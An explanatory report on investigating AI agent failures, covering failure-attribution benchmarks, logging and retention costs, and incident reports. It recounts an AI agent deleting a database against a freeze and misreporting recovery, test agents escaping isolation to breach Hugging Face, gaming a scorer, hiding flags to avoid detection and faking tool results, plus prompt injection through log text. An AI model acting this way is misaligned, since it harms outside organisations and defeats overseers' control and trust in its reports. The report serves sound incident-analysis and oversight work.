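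StepFinder found the labelled step in 29.6% of Who&When's short runs and 23.0% of its long ones, compared with 20.1% and 7.5% for GPT-4o's best results. It took 0.61 seconds per short run, while the fastest method that used a language model to read the log took 2.92 seconds. Zheng and colleagues tested newer models that appear more accurate than StepFinder, although on fewer runs. StepFinder's main advantage is therefore now its speed.

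It can also shortlist three steps, and the shortlist included the right one in 60% of short runs and 30% of long ones. Short runs average nine steps, so three chosen at random would include the right one about a third of the time.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models hold information about the decisive step in a failure that they leave out of their answers. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values, on labelled failures. For one model with seven billion parameters, the best prompt found 14% of decisive steps in short runs, while a probe found 48%. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the mistake and the parts that produced its answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30%.

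They conclude that the models often have the information but do not express it. However, the comparison favours the probes because they, unlike the prompted models, had learned from labelled examples. A probe could also pick up regularities in the labels, such as where in a run mistakes usually occur. Probing requires access to the model's internal values, which an outside investigator would not have for a closed model.

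Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* has an agent repeat a decision to see whether the outcome changes. It can also replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. To test the theory that an outdated address-book entry caused the failure, the firm could replace the entry that the search returned. Shah gives uncertainty ranges for the measured effects, which a one-word verdict from a language model lacks. But the method has not been tested on real failures, so nobody can compare its accuracy with the benchmark results.

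### Evidence before, during and after a run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores and compares 72 methods for catching an agent's failures. The methods use evidence from three stages: the agent's configuration before a run, the partial record during it, and the complete record afterwards. The table leaves out the paper's tests with planted faults.

| Evidence | Question | Measure | Simple reference | Range of scores |
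|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: configuration | Which permissions are unnecessary? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020 to 0.695 |
| During: coding tasks | Will the run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.534 to 0.818 |
| During: customer-service tasks | Will the run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.541 to 0.645 |
| After: coding tasks | Did the run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.319 to 0.850 |
| After: customer-service tasks | Did the run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.490 to 0.665 |
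| After: Who&When, short runs | Which step was decisive? | Accuracy | 0.119 | 0.048 to 0.452 |

F1 combines missed problems and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. The reference score of 0.601 is the result of flagging every permission, so even the best method improved only modestly on a rule that requires no judgement. AUC is the chance that a method rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

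Partial records gave nearly as much warning as complete ones, although the "during" scores average four points in the run, including its end. The kind of task mattered more. In customer service, the best early-warning method still rated the successful run as riskier in more than a third of pairs. A firm that held every email the method flagged would stop many harmless ones.

Some high scores were misleading. In one collection of configurations, the permission the agent needed was always listed first, so a rule that looked only at the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions without error. On the coding tasks, information about how steps depended on one another seemed to improve predictions by 0.147, but the gain disappeared once Zhao and colleagues controlled more flexibly for run length. They also planted faults in real runs, but a simple check could spot one kind of edit every time,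 and they did not treat any of the planted-fault results as evidence.

They left out Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with 12,326 traces, because its documentation does not record how the steps in a run depended on one another, which some of the methods require. It also does not show which planted failures came from the same original run, so they could not treat the failures as independent cases.

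### When only the text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no log, only a report or email that several agents wrote together. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose *implicit execution tracing*, which hides a signal in the text as the agents write it. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes its model's scores for possible next tokens. A single token is almost no evidence of which agent wrote it, but the choices form a pattern over a longer passage. An auditor who holds all the keys checks which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text and marks where the best match changes.

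*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports that the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent when there were four to six agents. A harder test used Who&When logs with all the agents' names removed. The method first had to recover which agent wrote what, and a language model then named the agent responsible for the failure. The answer was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% for methods without the hidden signal.

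The two sets of figures measure different things, since knowing who wrote a passage does not show who caused a failure. The second result is also weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues calculate that someone who knew which agents took part could correctly guess the responsible one in 29% of the short runs and 12% of the long ones.

The method also works only if every agent adds its signal beforehand and someone trustworthy keeps the keys. An auditor can recover the order of the passages but not who gave instructions to whom. For the misdirected contract, the signal might show which agent wrote the covering note. The address is probably too short to carry a reliable pattern, and it would carry none if a tool inserted it.

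### Wrong answers and human time

Most failures in these benchmarks are wrong answers to research questions, faulty code or unfinished web tasks. The systems ran without incident but produced a bad result, which a test or a reference answer could expose. With the misdirected contract, the firm also needs to know whether somebody approved the email and which policy applied. None of the attribution benchmarks tests whether a method can establish a breach of policy or divide responsibility between a firm and its supplier.

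These experiments also provide little evidence on whether the software saves investigators time. The clearest measure of manual effort is the 84 hours that Who&When's experts spent labelling without software help. Suppose an investigator needs 27 minutes to find the decisive step alone and 5 minutes to check a suggested one. If the suggestion is right 30% of the time, the average is 5 + 0.7 × 27, or about 24 minutes. At 50% accuracy, the average is 18.5 minutes.

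The five-minute figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the investigator always recognises a wrong suggestion. That may be optimistic, since DoVer's reviewers could find no clear error at some of the steps that experts had agreed were at fault. If the firm accepted a plausible but wrong suggestion, it might correct the address book and leave the faulty component running, which could do more harm than the time saved was worth.

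## Surveys and scans of what organisations record and pay

The researchers who built TraceElephant had full records of every failure because they set up the recording themselves. An investigator at a firm has only the records that the firm, its suppliers and the makers of its tools chose to keep. Public code and documentation provide the most direct evidence about those choices, and surveys add managers' accounts of their own companies.

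### A scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues built Agent Audit, a program that searches an agent's source code for known security weaknesses without running it. In six prominent open-source projects, it produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. Nearly two-thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever input the language model gives them. An email tool with this weakness would send a contract to any address in the tool call, even one that isn't in the address book.

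These are counts of security weaknesses, which are only a proxy for auditability. Nian and colleagues overstate the link when they argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. A gateway could log every argument of an unchecked call and give an investigator a good record. A project could also pass all 57 of the scanner's rules and log nothing. SWE-agent was one of the six projects, and the gaps that Dai and colleagues found in its logs came from a recording fault, not a security hole.

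Many of the findings may also be false alarms. Agent Audit later scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide permissions. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but only 134 of their 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

In one OpenClaw finding that bears directly on audits, an add-on contained an instruction for the agent to edit a memory file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An investigator with the log of a later session might see the changed behaviour but not its cause. One open problem that Nian and colleagues list is how to build a scanner that predicts from code which parts of a record will be missing. A simple version could list every function that acts on the outside world and check whether each one logs the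 recipient and the approval.

### What developers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents using public information available by the end of 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main models.

| Subject | What developers disclose | Source |
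|---|---|---|
| Logging | 10 of 30 agents show detailed traces of their actions; 6 show only summarised reasoning | Staufer and colleagues |
| Monitoring | 12 of 30 agents offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | Staufer and colleagues |
| Sandboxing | Documented for 9 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |
| Versions | 7 of 13 companies disclose how they number and retire model versions | Wan and colleagues |
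| Training data | Companies meet 15% of the indicators on size, composition and access, on average | Wan and colleagues |

Records may exist even where they are not documented. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, and for many business products they could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. Conversely, a trace that a user can watch on screen may not be available to an auditor a month later.

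The agent index also shows how hard it can be to get an independent record of an agent's activity from the websites it used. Only seven agents publish stable identifiers that a website can check. Six appear to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a website's log may not distinguish the agent from an employee. Only ChatGPT Agent signed each request, which lets the website confirm where it came from.

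Versioning is the most useful item in Wan and colleagues' index for the firm with the misdirected contract. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no versioning protocol, so their customers may struggle to tell which model was answering on a given day. The companies averaged 43% on "post-deployment monitoring", but that category covers matters such as bug bounties and incident reporting, and none of the index's 100 indicators covers logs of individual runs or signed model files.

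The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, so much of the fall may reflect stricter questions. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks, which fits the idea that buyers can help govern AI. However, Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same category, scored only 39.

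### What companies say they keep

Public documents reveal little about what a company stores internally. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* describes a June 2026 survey by the software company Dynatrace of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations discard or never collect an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering. The enterprises spend an average of close to $2.5 million a year each on logging tools, and two-thirds said their approach to logs now costs more than it is worth.

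Dynatrace sells monitoring software that includes log management, so it gains if readers decide that their current tools cost too much and keep too few logs. The survey also covered logs of every kind, so a company could discard 86% of its entries, most of them routine server messages, and still have a record of every action its agents took.

Help Net Security reports that the people who decide to cut logs usually work in platform or cost-control teams with spending targets, and the people who later need the logs work elsewhere. This is the under-investment problem inside a single company, because the team that saves the money bears little of the loss when an investigation fails.

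The advisory firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), and 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Among organisations still piloting AI, 7% were very confident, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it. Nearly three in four organisations were giving agents access to their data and processes, but only one in five had a tested plan for responding to an AI failure.

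Grant Thornton goes on to say that organisations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass such an audit. The survey can't support this, because it measured respondents' confidence and nobody carried out the audits. Only 234 of the respondents worked in IT, where people are most likely to know which logs exist. Grant Thornton also sells advice on closing the gap it describes.

Incident responders have reason to doubt such confidence. In the Help Net Security interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue discusses cases in which employees used AI tools without their employer's approval. She says clients have repeatedly taken three days to look for logs and then reported that they could not find them, or had never stored them though they believed they had. The firewall's record of connections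 to AI services is often the clearest evidence of what left the company, and it is typically the first to disappear.

Her account is one company's experience and gives no count of cases. Responders also see only organisations that have had an incident and asked for help, and these may keep worse records than most. Still, a survey of managers would miss the error she describes, because a manager who wrongly believes that the logs exist would report being confident.

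Wityak also gives some practical evidence of the incentive not to keep records. She has seen clients fare worse with regulators and insurers because their own documents showed that they knew a control was necessary but had not put it in place. She advises companies to write down why they postponed the control and what they did in the meantime.

### When records expire

A log is useful only if the firm still has it when someone discovers the failure. The records of one email are usually spread across several systems, each with its own *retention period*, the time before it deletes an entry. Suppose the firm's tool gateway keeps records for 30 days, its authorization server for 90 days and its mail gateway for a year. The later the stranger writes back, the less the firm may be able to establish about the misdirected contract.

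| Discovery | Surviving records | What the firm can establish |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 days | All three | The email broke the policy, and the agent gave the wrong address |
| After 60 days | Authorization server and mail gateway | The email broke the policy, but either the agent or the mail tool may have introduced the wrong address |
| After 200 days | Mail gateway only | The file went to the stranger, but someone may have approved it |

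After 200 days the finding changes from a violation to undecidable, although the email has not changed. The firm can suspend deletion as soon as it receives a complaint, but that protects only the records it still has. Even where the law sets a minimum retention period, the firm may need a longer one if its failures tend to be discovered late.

When a firm uses a hosted model, the supplier may also keep a copy of each prompt and answer, though its default retention period may be shorter than the firm's. Some customers prefer a *zero-retention contract*, under which the supplier keeps no prompts or answers after responding. This protects confidential documents but removes the kind of outside copy that Dai and colleagues used to check their ledger. It also means that a firm that fails to save a response cannot recover it.

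### A yearly estimate for one agent service

Deleting records early makes financial sense only if keeping them is expensive. A hypothetical service that completes 100,000 runs a month and stores 200 kilobytes for each generates 20 gigabytes of records a month. If the firm keeps records for a year, a full archive holds 240 gigabytes. The workloads, prices and wages below are round assumptions, not supplier quotes.

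| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in new records | 240 GB at $1 per GB | $240 |
| Storage | 240 GB at $0.025 per GB per month | $72 |
| Searches | 20 a month, each reading the whole archive, at $5 per 1,000 GB | $288 |
| Human review | 100 runs a month, 10 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $12,000 |
| Total | | $12,600 |

Review accounts for 95% of the total. The other three items come to $600, or a twentieth of a cent per run. Keeping the records for a second year would add $360, while cutting retention to 30 days would save only $330. If each review took 27 minutes, the average time Who&When's experts spent on a failure, review would cost $32,400.

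When records are large, storing and searching them can cost more than reviewing them. An agent that operates a computer through its screen might save a screenshot at every step and store 20 megabytes per run, a hundred times as much. Intake, storage and searches would then cost $60,000, five times the cost of review. Indexing runs by correlation identifier would remove most of the $28,800 spent on searches, because investigators would not have to read the whole archive each time.

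The $2.5 million that Dynatrace reports would cover more than 4,000 services like this one at $600 a year each. Large enterprises log far more than their agents' actions, and they may pay much higher prices for commercial tools. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the logging. Even so, it suggests that a company under pressure to cut its logging bill would save very little by first cutting compact records of what its agents did.

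### How sampling affects the record

Many companies cut logging costs by *sampling*, which means keeping only some records. If a company keeps records of a random share of its runs, its machine costs and the chance that any particular failure was recorded both fall in proportion.

| Share of runs kept | Intake, storage and searches per year | Chance that one given failure is on record | Chance that at least one of five similar failures is |
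|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $600 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | $300 | 50% | 97% |
| 14% | $84 | 14% | 53% |
| 1% | $6 | 1% | 5% |

The third row corresponds to discarding 86% of records at random, though real companies rarely discard records that way. They tend to drop whole categories they consider repetitive, so the record of a given failure may be certain to be kept or certain to be lost. Random sampling can still reveal a fault that recurs often, but it is a poor way to prepare for a dispute about one email, because the firm needs the record of that particular email.

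Sampling does more damage when several systems do it independently. If the tool gateway, authorization server and mail gateway each keep a random 10% of their entries, all three entries for the same email survive in only one case in 1,000. If the systems instead used the correlation identifier to decide what to keep, they would all retain the same runs, and all three entries would survive in one case in ten.

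A better compromise is to keep a short record of every action and a full record of only some runs. If each action record took two kilobytes, each run had one action and 10% of runs were recorded in full, the firm would store an average of 22 kilobytes per run, about a ninth of the original amount. The short records would include the recipient, file hash and approval for every email. For 90% of runs, however, an investigator could not trace a wrong address back to the address-book search.

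Human review is also a form of sampling, and the sample is very small. The reviewers in this example read 100 of 100,000 runs a month, so they have a 0.1% chance of seeing a single misdirected email. But they would have a 63% chance each month of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs. To have an even chance of seeing a single failure, they would have to read half of all runs, which would cost $6 million a year.

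Reviewers therefore have to rely on complaints and automatic alerts to choose which runs to read. A firm could also have an AI agent read everything, but Help Net Security points out that an agent that acts on logs becomes a target. Someone who can get text into a log entry, for instance in an email subject line, may be able to plant an instruction for the agent.

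## Incident reports of 2025 and 2026

When an AI agent does damage outside a laboratory, investigators can use only the records that exist. Incident reports are therefore a rough test of how well logging and the other measures work in practice.

A small incident in July 2025 showed that an agent's account of its own actions, generated after the event, can be unreliable. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. When he discovered the loss and questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion but incorrectly told him that he could not recover the data, which the platform's rollback function later restored. Lemkin could check the agent's answers only against the database and its backups, which could not show why the agent had ignored the freeze.

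### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could use these records to follow the intruder through its own systems, but not to identify the model.

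The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes several occasions when staff had noticed something wrong.

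| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were using an improvised message board, and some had unauthorised internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
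| 5 July | An internal software server had failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the rebuilt server | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

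The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. OpenAI's report mentions no alert in those three days. The 19 July alert concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Detection in the narrow sense had worked several times by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert was one that OpenAI failed to act on. The responders correctly identified the run and the message board but judged that the run could continue. A better log would not have changed that decision. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

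OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of *chains of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. It claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI is making the claim about an incident it already understood, and it gives no figure for false alarms. Another change deals more directly with what went wrong in June. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

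### How the two companies' records matched

On 17 July, the day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that both were investigating the same agents.

They found out by comparing records. While following up the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face about them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. In its investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers.

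The shared credentials, server address and account name served as correlation identifiers, although nobody had planned this. From its own records, Hugging Face could describe the attack but could not identify its source. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved, but it needed Hugging Face's records to learn what they had done there. The match between the records was also much stronger evidence than either company's account of itself, because separate organisations had written them.

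### What the transcripts revealed

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their chains of thought, and on a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

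These records showed that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. But METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce the flags. The agents held the flags back because they believed that the scorer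 would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI was not running any such check.

A list of actions could not have shown whether the agents were only trying to get the answers or were trying to deceive the scorer, since an agent might download a private dataset for either reason. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better might be enough to stop the first kind of agent but would do little about the second. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to the public account replaced a strong statement about answer keys with a more cautious one. He argues that dated corrections are useful because they preserve what each organisation knew at the time.

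OpenAI's figures support part of METR's explanation. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR believes many of the unsolved tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, which would have given agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

### Missing and false entries

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a selection tends to omit anything investigators do not yet know about. METR tested the selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could find the agent for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the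 attack activity.

OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time METR matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent, and 93 of them to the exact action. It concluded that it had records of a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. This is the best practical example so far of testing a record for completeness. The board served as an independent record, like the mail gateway's list in the case of the misdirected contract.

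The larger set changed the findings as well as the coverage. METR had thought that a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase. On its third visit, it learned that the word was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators.

Some information was missing even from the larger set:

- **Times.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The tests also favoured stretches with many known times.
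- **Lost activity.** When an agent's container reset, part of its transcript disappeared. METR estimates that this removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.
- **Possible edits to the board.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the machines that hosted it. METR considers it unlikely that they altered the messages significantly but cannot rule it out.

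The most serious problem was false entries. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command when something else had happened. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and it found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry. However, more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

OpenAI reports that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two reports cover different runs or logs. METR's finding is the safer one to plan for when designing an audit record. An agent that can interfere with the software that runs its commands can put a false result into the record, and hashing or signing the record would only preserve it.

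### AI readers that believed the agents

Three people could not read the transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. In a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the main problem with this AI analysis was that it was "very credulous".

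In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it a temporary diagnostic, but the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader that METR used to review the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Other AI readers made plainer mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice some of these errors for some time.

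The best models often missed the decisive step in much shorter benchmark runs, so errors like these are unsurprising. Credulity is worse than random error because it biases every summary in the same direction. METR warns that its report may present the agents' reasoning too charitably or exaggerate how well they coordinated.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer was also a problem because the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of it lying about the transcripts, but doubts that it would have detected one. Models from another company might have missed different things, but people would still have needed to check a random sample of the conclusions against the original transcripts. METR found this kind of check hard because short extracts made little sense without context.

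METR says it could not have investigated an incident of this size in the time available without AI help. The counts and the timeline are easier to trust than the descriptions of motive, because METR could check some of them against the message board and a small set of exact times from OpenAI.

### Delay in noticing and delay in telling

Before an incident can be disclosed, someone has to notice it and then tell the people affected. Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice an incident, but may not shorten the delay between noticing it and disclosing it.

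| Incident | Delay in noticing | Delay in telling |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, detection by Hugging Face | It cut off the agents within three days of their first access to production data | Three days from the cut-off to its public announcement |
| Hugging Face, detection by OpenAI | Nine days from that first access to identifying its own agents' involvement | It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day |
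| UK AI Security Institute's test incident | The institute contained it within an hour | Not part of this figure |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear from the two dates | 84 days at most, from access on 18 June to telling the government on 10 September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Unclear from the two dates | Almost four months at most, from April to the disclosure on 30 July |

OpenAI took nine days to understand what its agents had done, but told Hugging Face quickly once it knew. A duty to report incidents within a day would not have shortened those nine days. Earlier alerts also complicate that figure, because staff had noticed related behaviour weeks before they understood where it could lead.

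The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contained an incident during its own cyber testing in one hour. OpenAI's figure of nine days measures something different, the time it took to connect its agents to damage at another company.

The Medicare case involved a portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme. The responsible party could have spent almost all of the 84 days unaware of the access, or could have known for almost all of them without reporting it. To tell which, a regulator would also need the date on which that party discovered the access. The delay also threatens the evidence. If the records had the same retention periods as in the earlier example of the misdirected contract, the tool gateway's 30-day log would have been deleted by 10 September, and the authorization server's 90-day log would have had six days left.

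The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Here too, the dates of first access and disclosure don't establish when the company noticed. Anthropic may have noticed in April and taken three to four months to tell the public, or the breaches may have gone undetected until late July.

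### Independent root-cause investigations

Shortly before METR began its work at OpenAI, it proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these investigations would examine what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse. They would also examine the cause, including whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would address it.

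METR's investigation at OpenAI was much narrower than its proposal.

| What METR proposes | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, but no direct access to data in OpenAI's systems |
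| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Permission to search the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits |

METR also suggests *ablation* tests to get the strongest evidence about causes. In these tests, researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. People outside the company need access to the training process to run them.

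OpenAI withheld the research model for a safety reason. After the incident, it deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This also ruled out running the model again to see how often it would make the same choices. A company could allow tests of a dangerous model in a sealed environment, but it would need confidence that the environment was secure, and the incident had just given OpenAI reason to doubt that.

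The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thinks is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. METR's report therefore can't confirm the account in OpenAI's report.

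OpenAI's main stated reason for redactions was intellectual property. It removed some details of how it trained and used the research model, along with some figures on the scale of the tests. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. This concern is reasonable up to a point, since a competitor could learn from such details. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, replies that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

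The redactions probably did little harm to METR's account of what the agents did. METR marked the important ones and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. A root-cause investigation would be harder to publish with redactions, because the evidence about the cause is in the training details that OpenAI considers confidential. OpenAI studied this evidence itself and found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure increased during one of the research model's training runs, and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for it, but outsiders cannot check that finding.

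METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. It acknowledges that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a guaranteed right of access would not have to worry about future invitations.

### Incidents that never reach a report

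These cases are a poor sample of what goes wrong because they all became public. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim kept good logs and announced the attack. If the agents had entered a company without useful logs, it might never have noticed, and OpenAI would have had only its own records. Failures that leave no record cannot appear in incident reports, so a collection of these reports will make records look more useful than they are.

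Companies also largely choose which incidents to publish. In the New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, said he could not be sure the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented, because reporting was still voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, to which four companies contributed internal models and information, documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's account of the report gives no total number of runs, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from it. A higher count at one company would not prove that its agents were worse, because a company that reads its agents' transcripts will find incidents that another company misses.

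## Court cases, laws and contracts that turn on records

A company can often choose which incidents to publish, but has less choice once someone sues it. In two American lawsuits, one about a fatal car crash and the other about copyright, judges have had to decide which records a company must keep or hand over.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

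After a crash, a Tesla packages its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot straight after the crash. Tesla's system confirmed its arrival, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

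Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and began asking for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found camera video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded the car had never sent one.

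In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because starting the unit could trigger software updates that might destroy the data. He worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the unit's storage, and within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted it had had the data all along.

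The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. Courts usually reserve such severe sanctions for wilful or bad-faith conduct. According to testimony, someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in the company's central database, but Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data themselves.

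At trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and later a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, distances it would cover in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles an hour. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The data could show what the car had detected and when, but the jury had to decide how to divide responsibility between McGee and Tesla.

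In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

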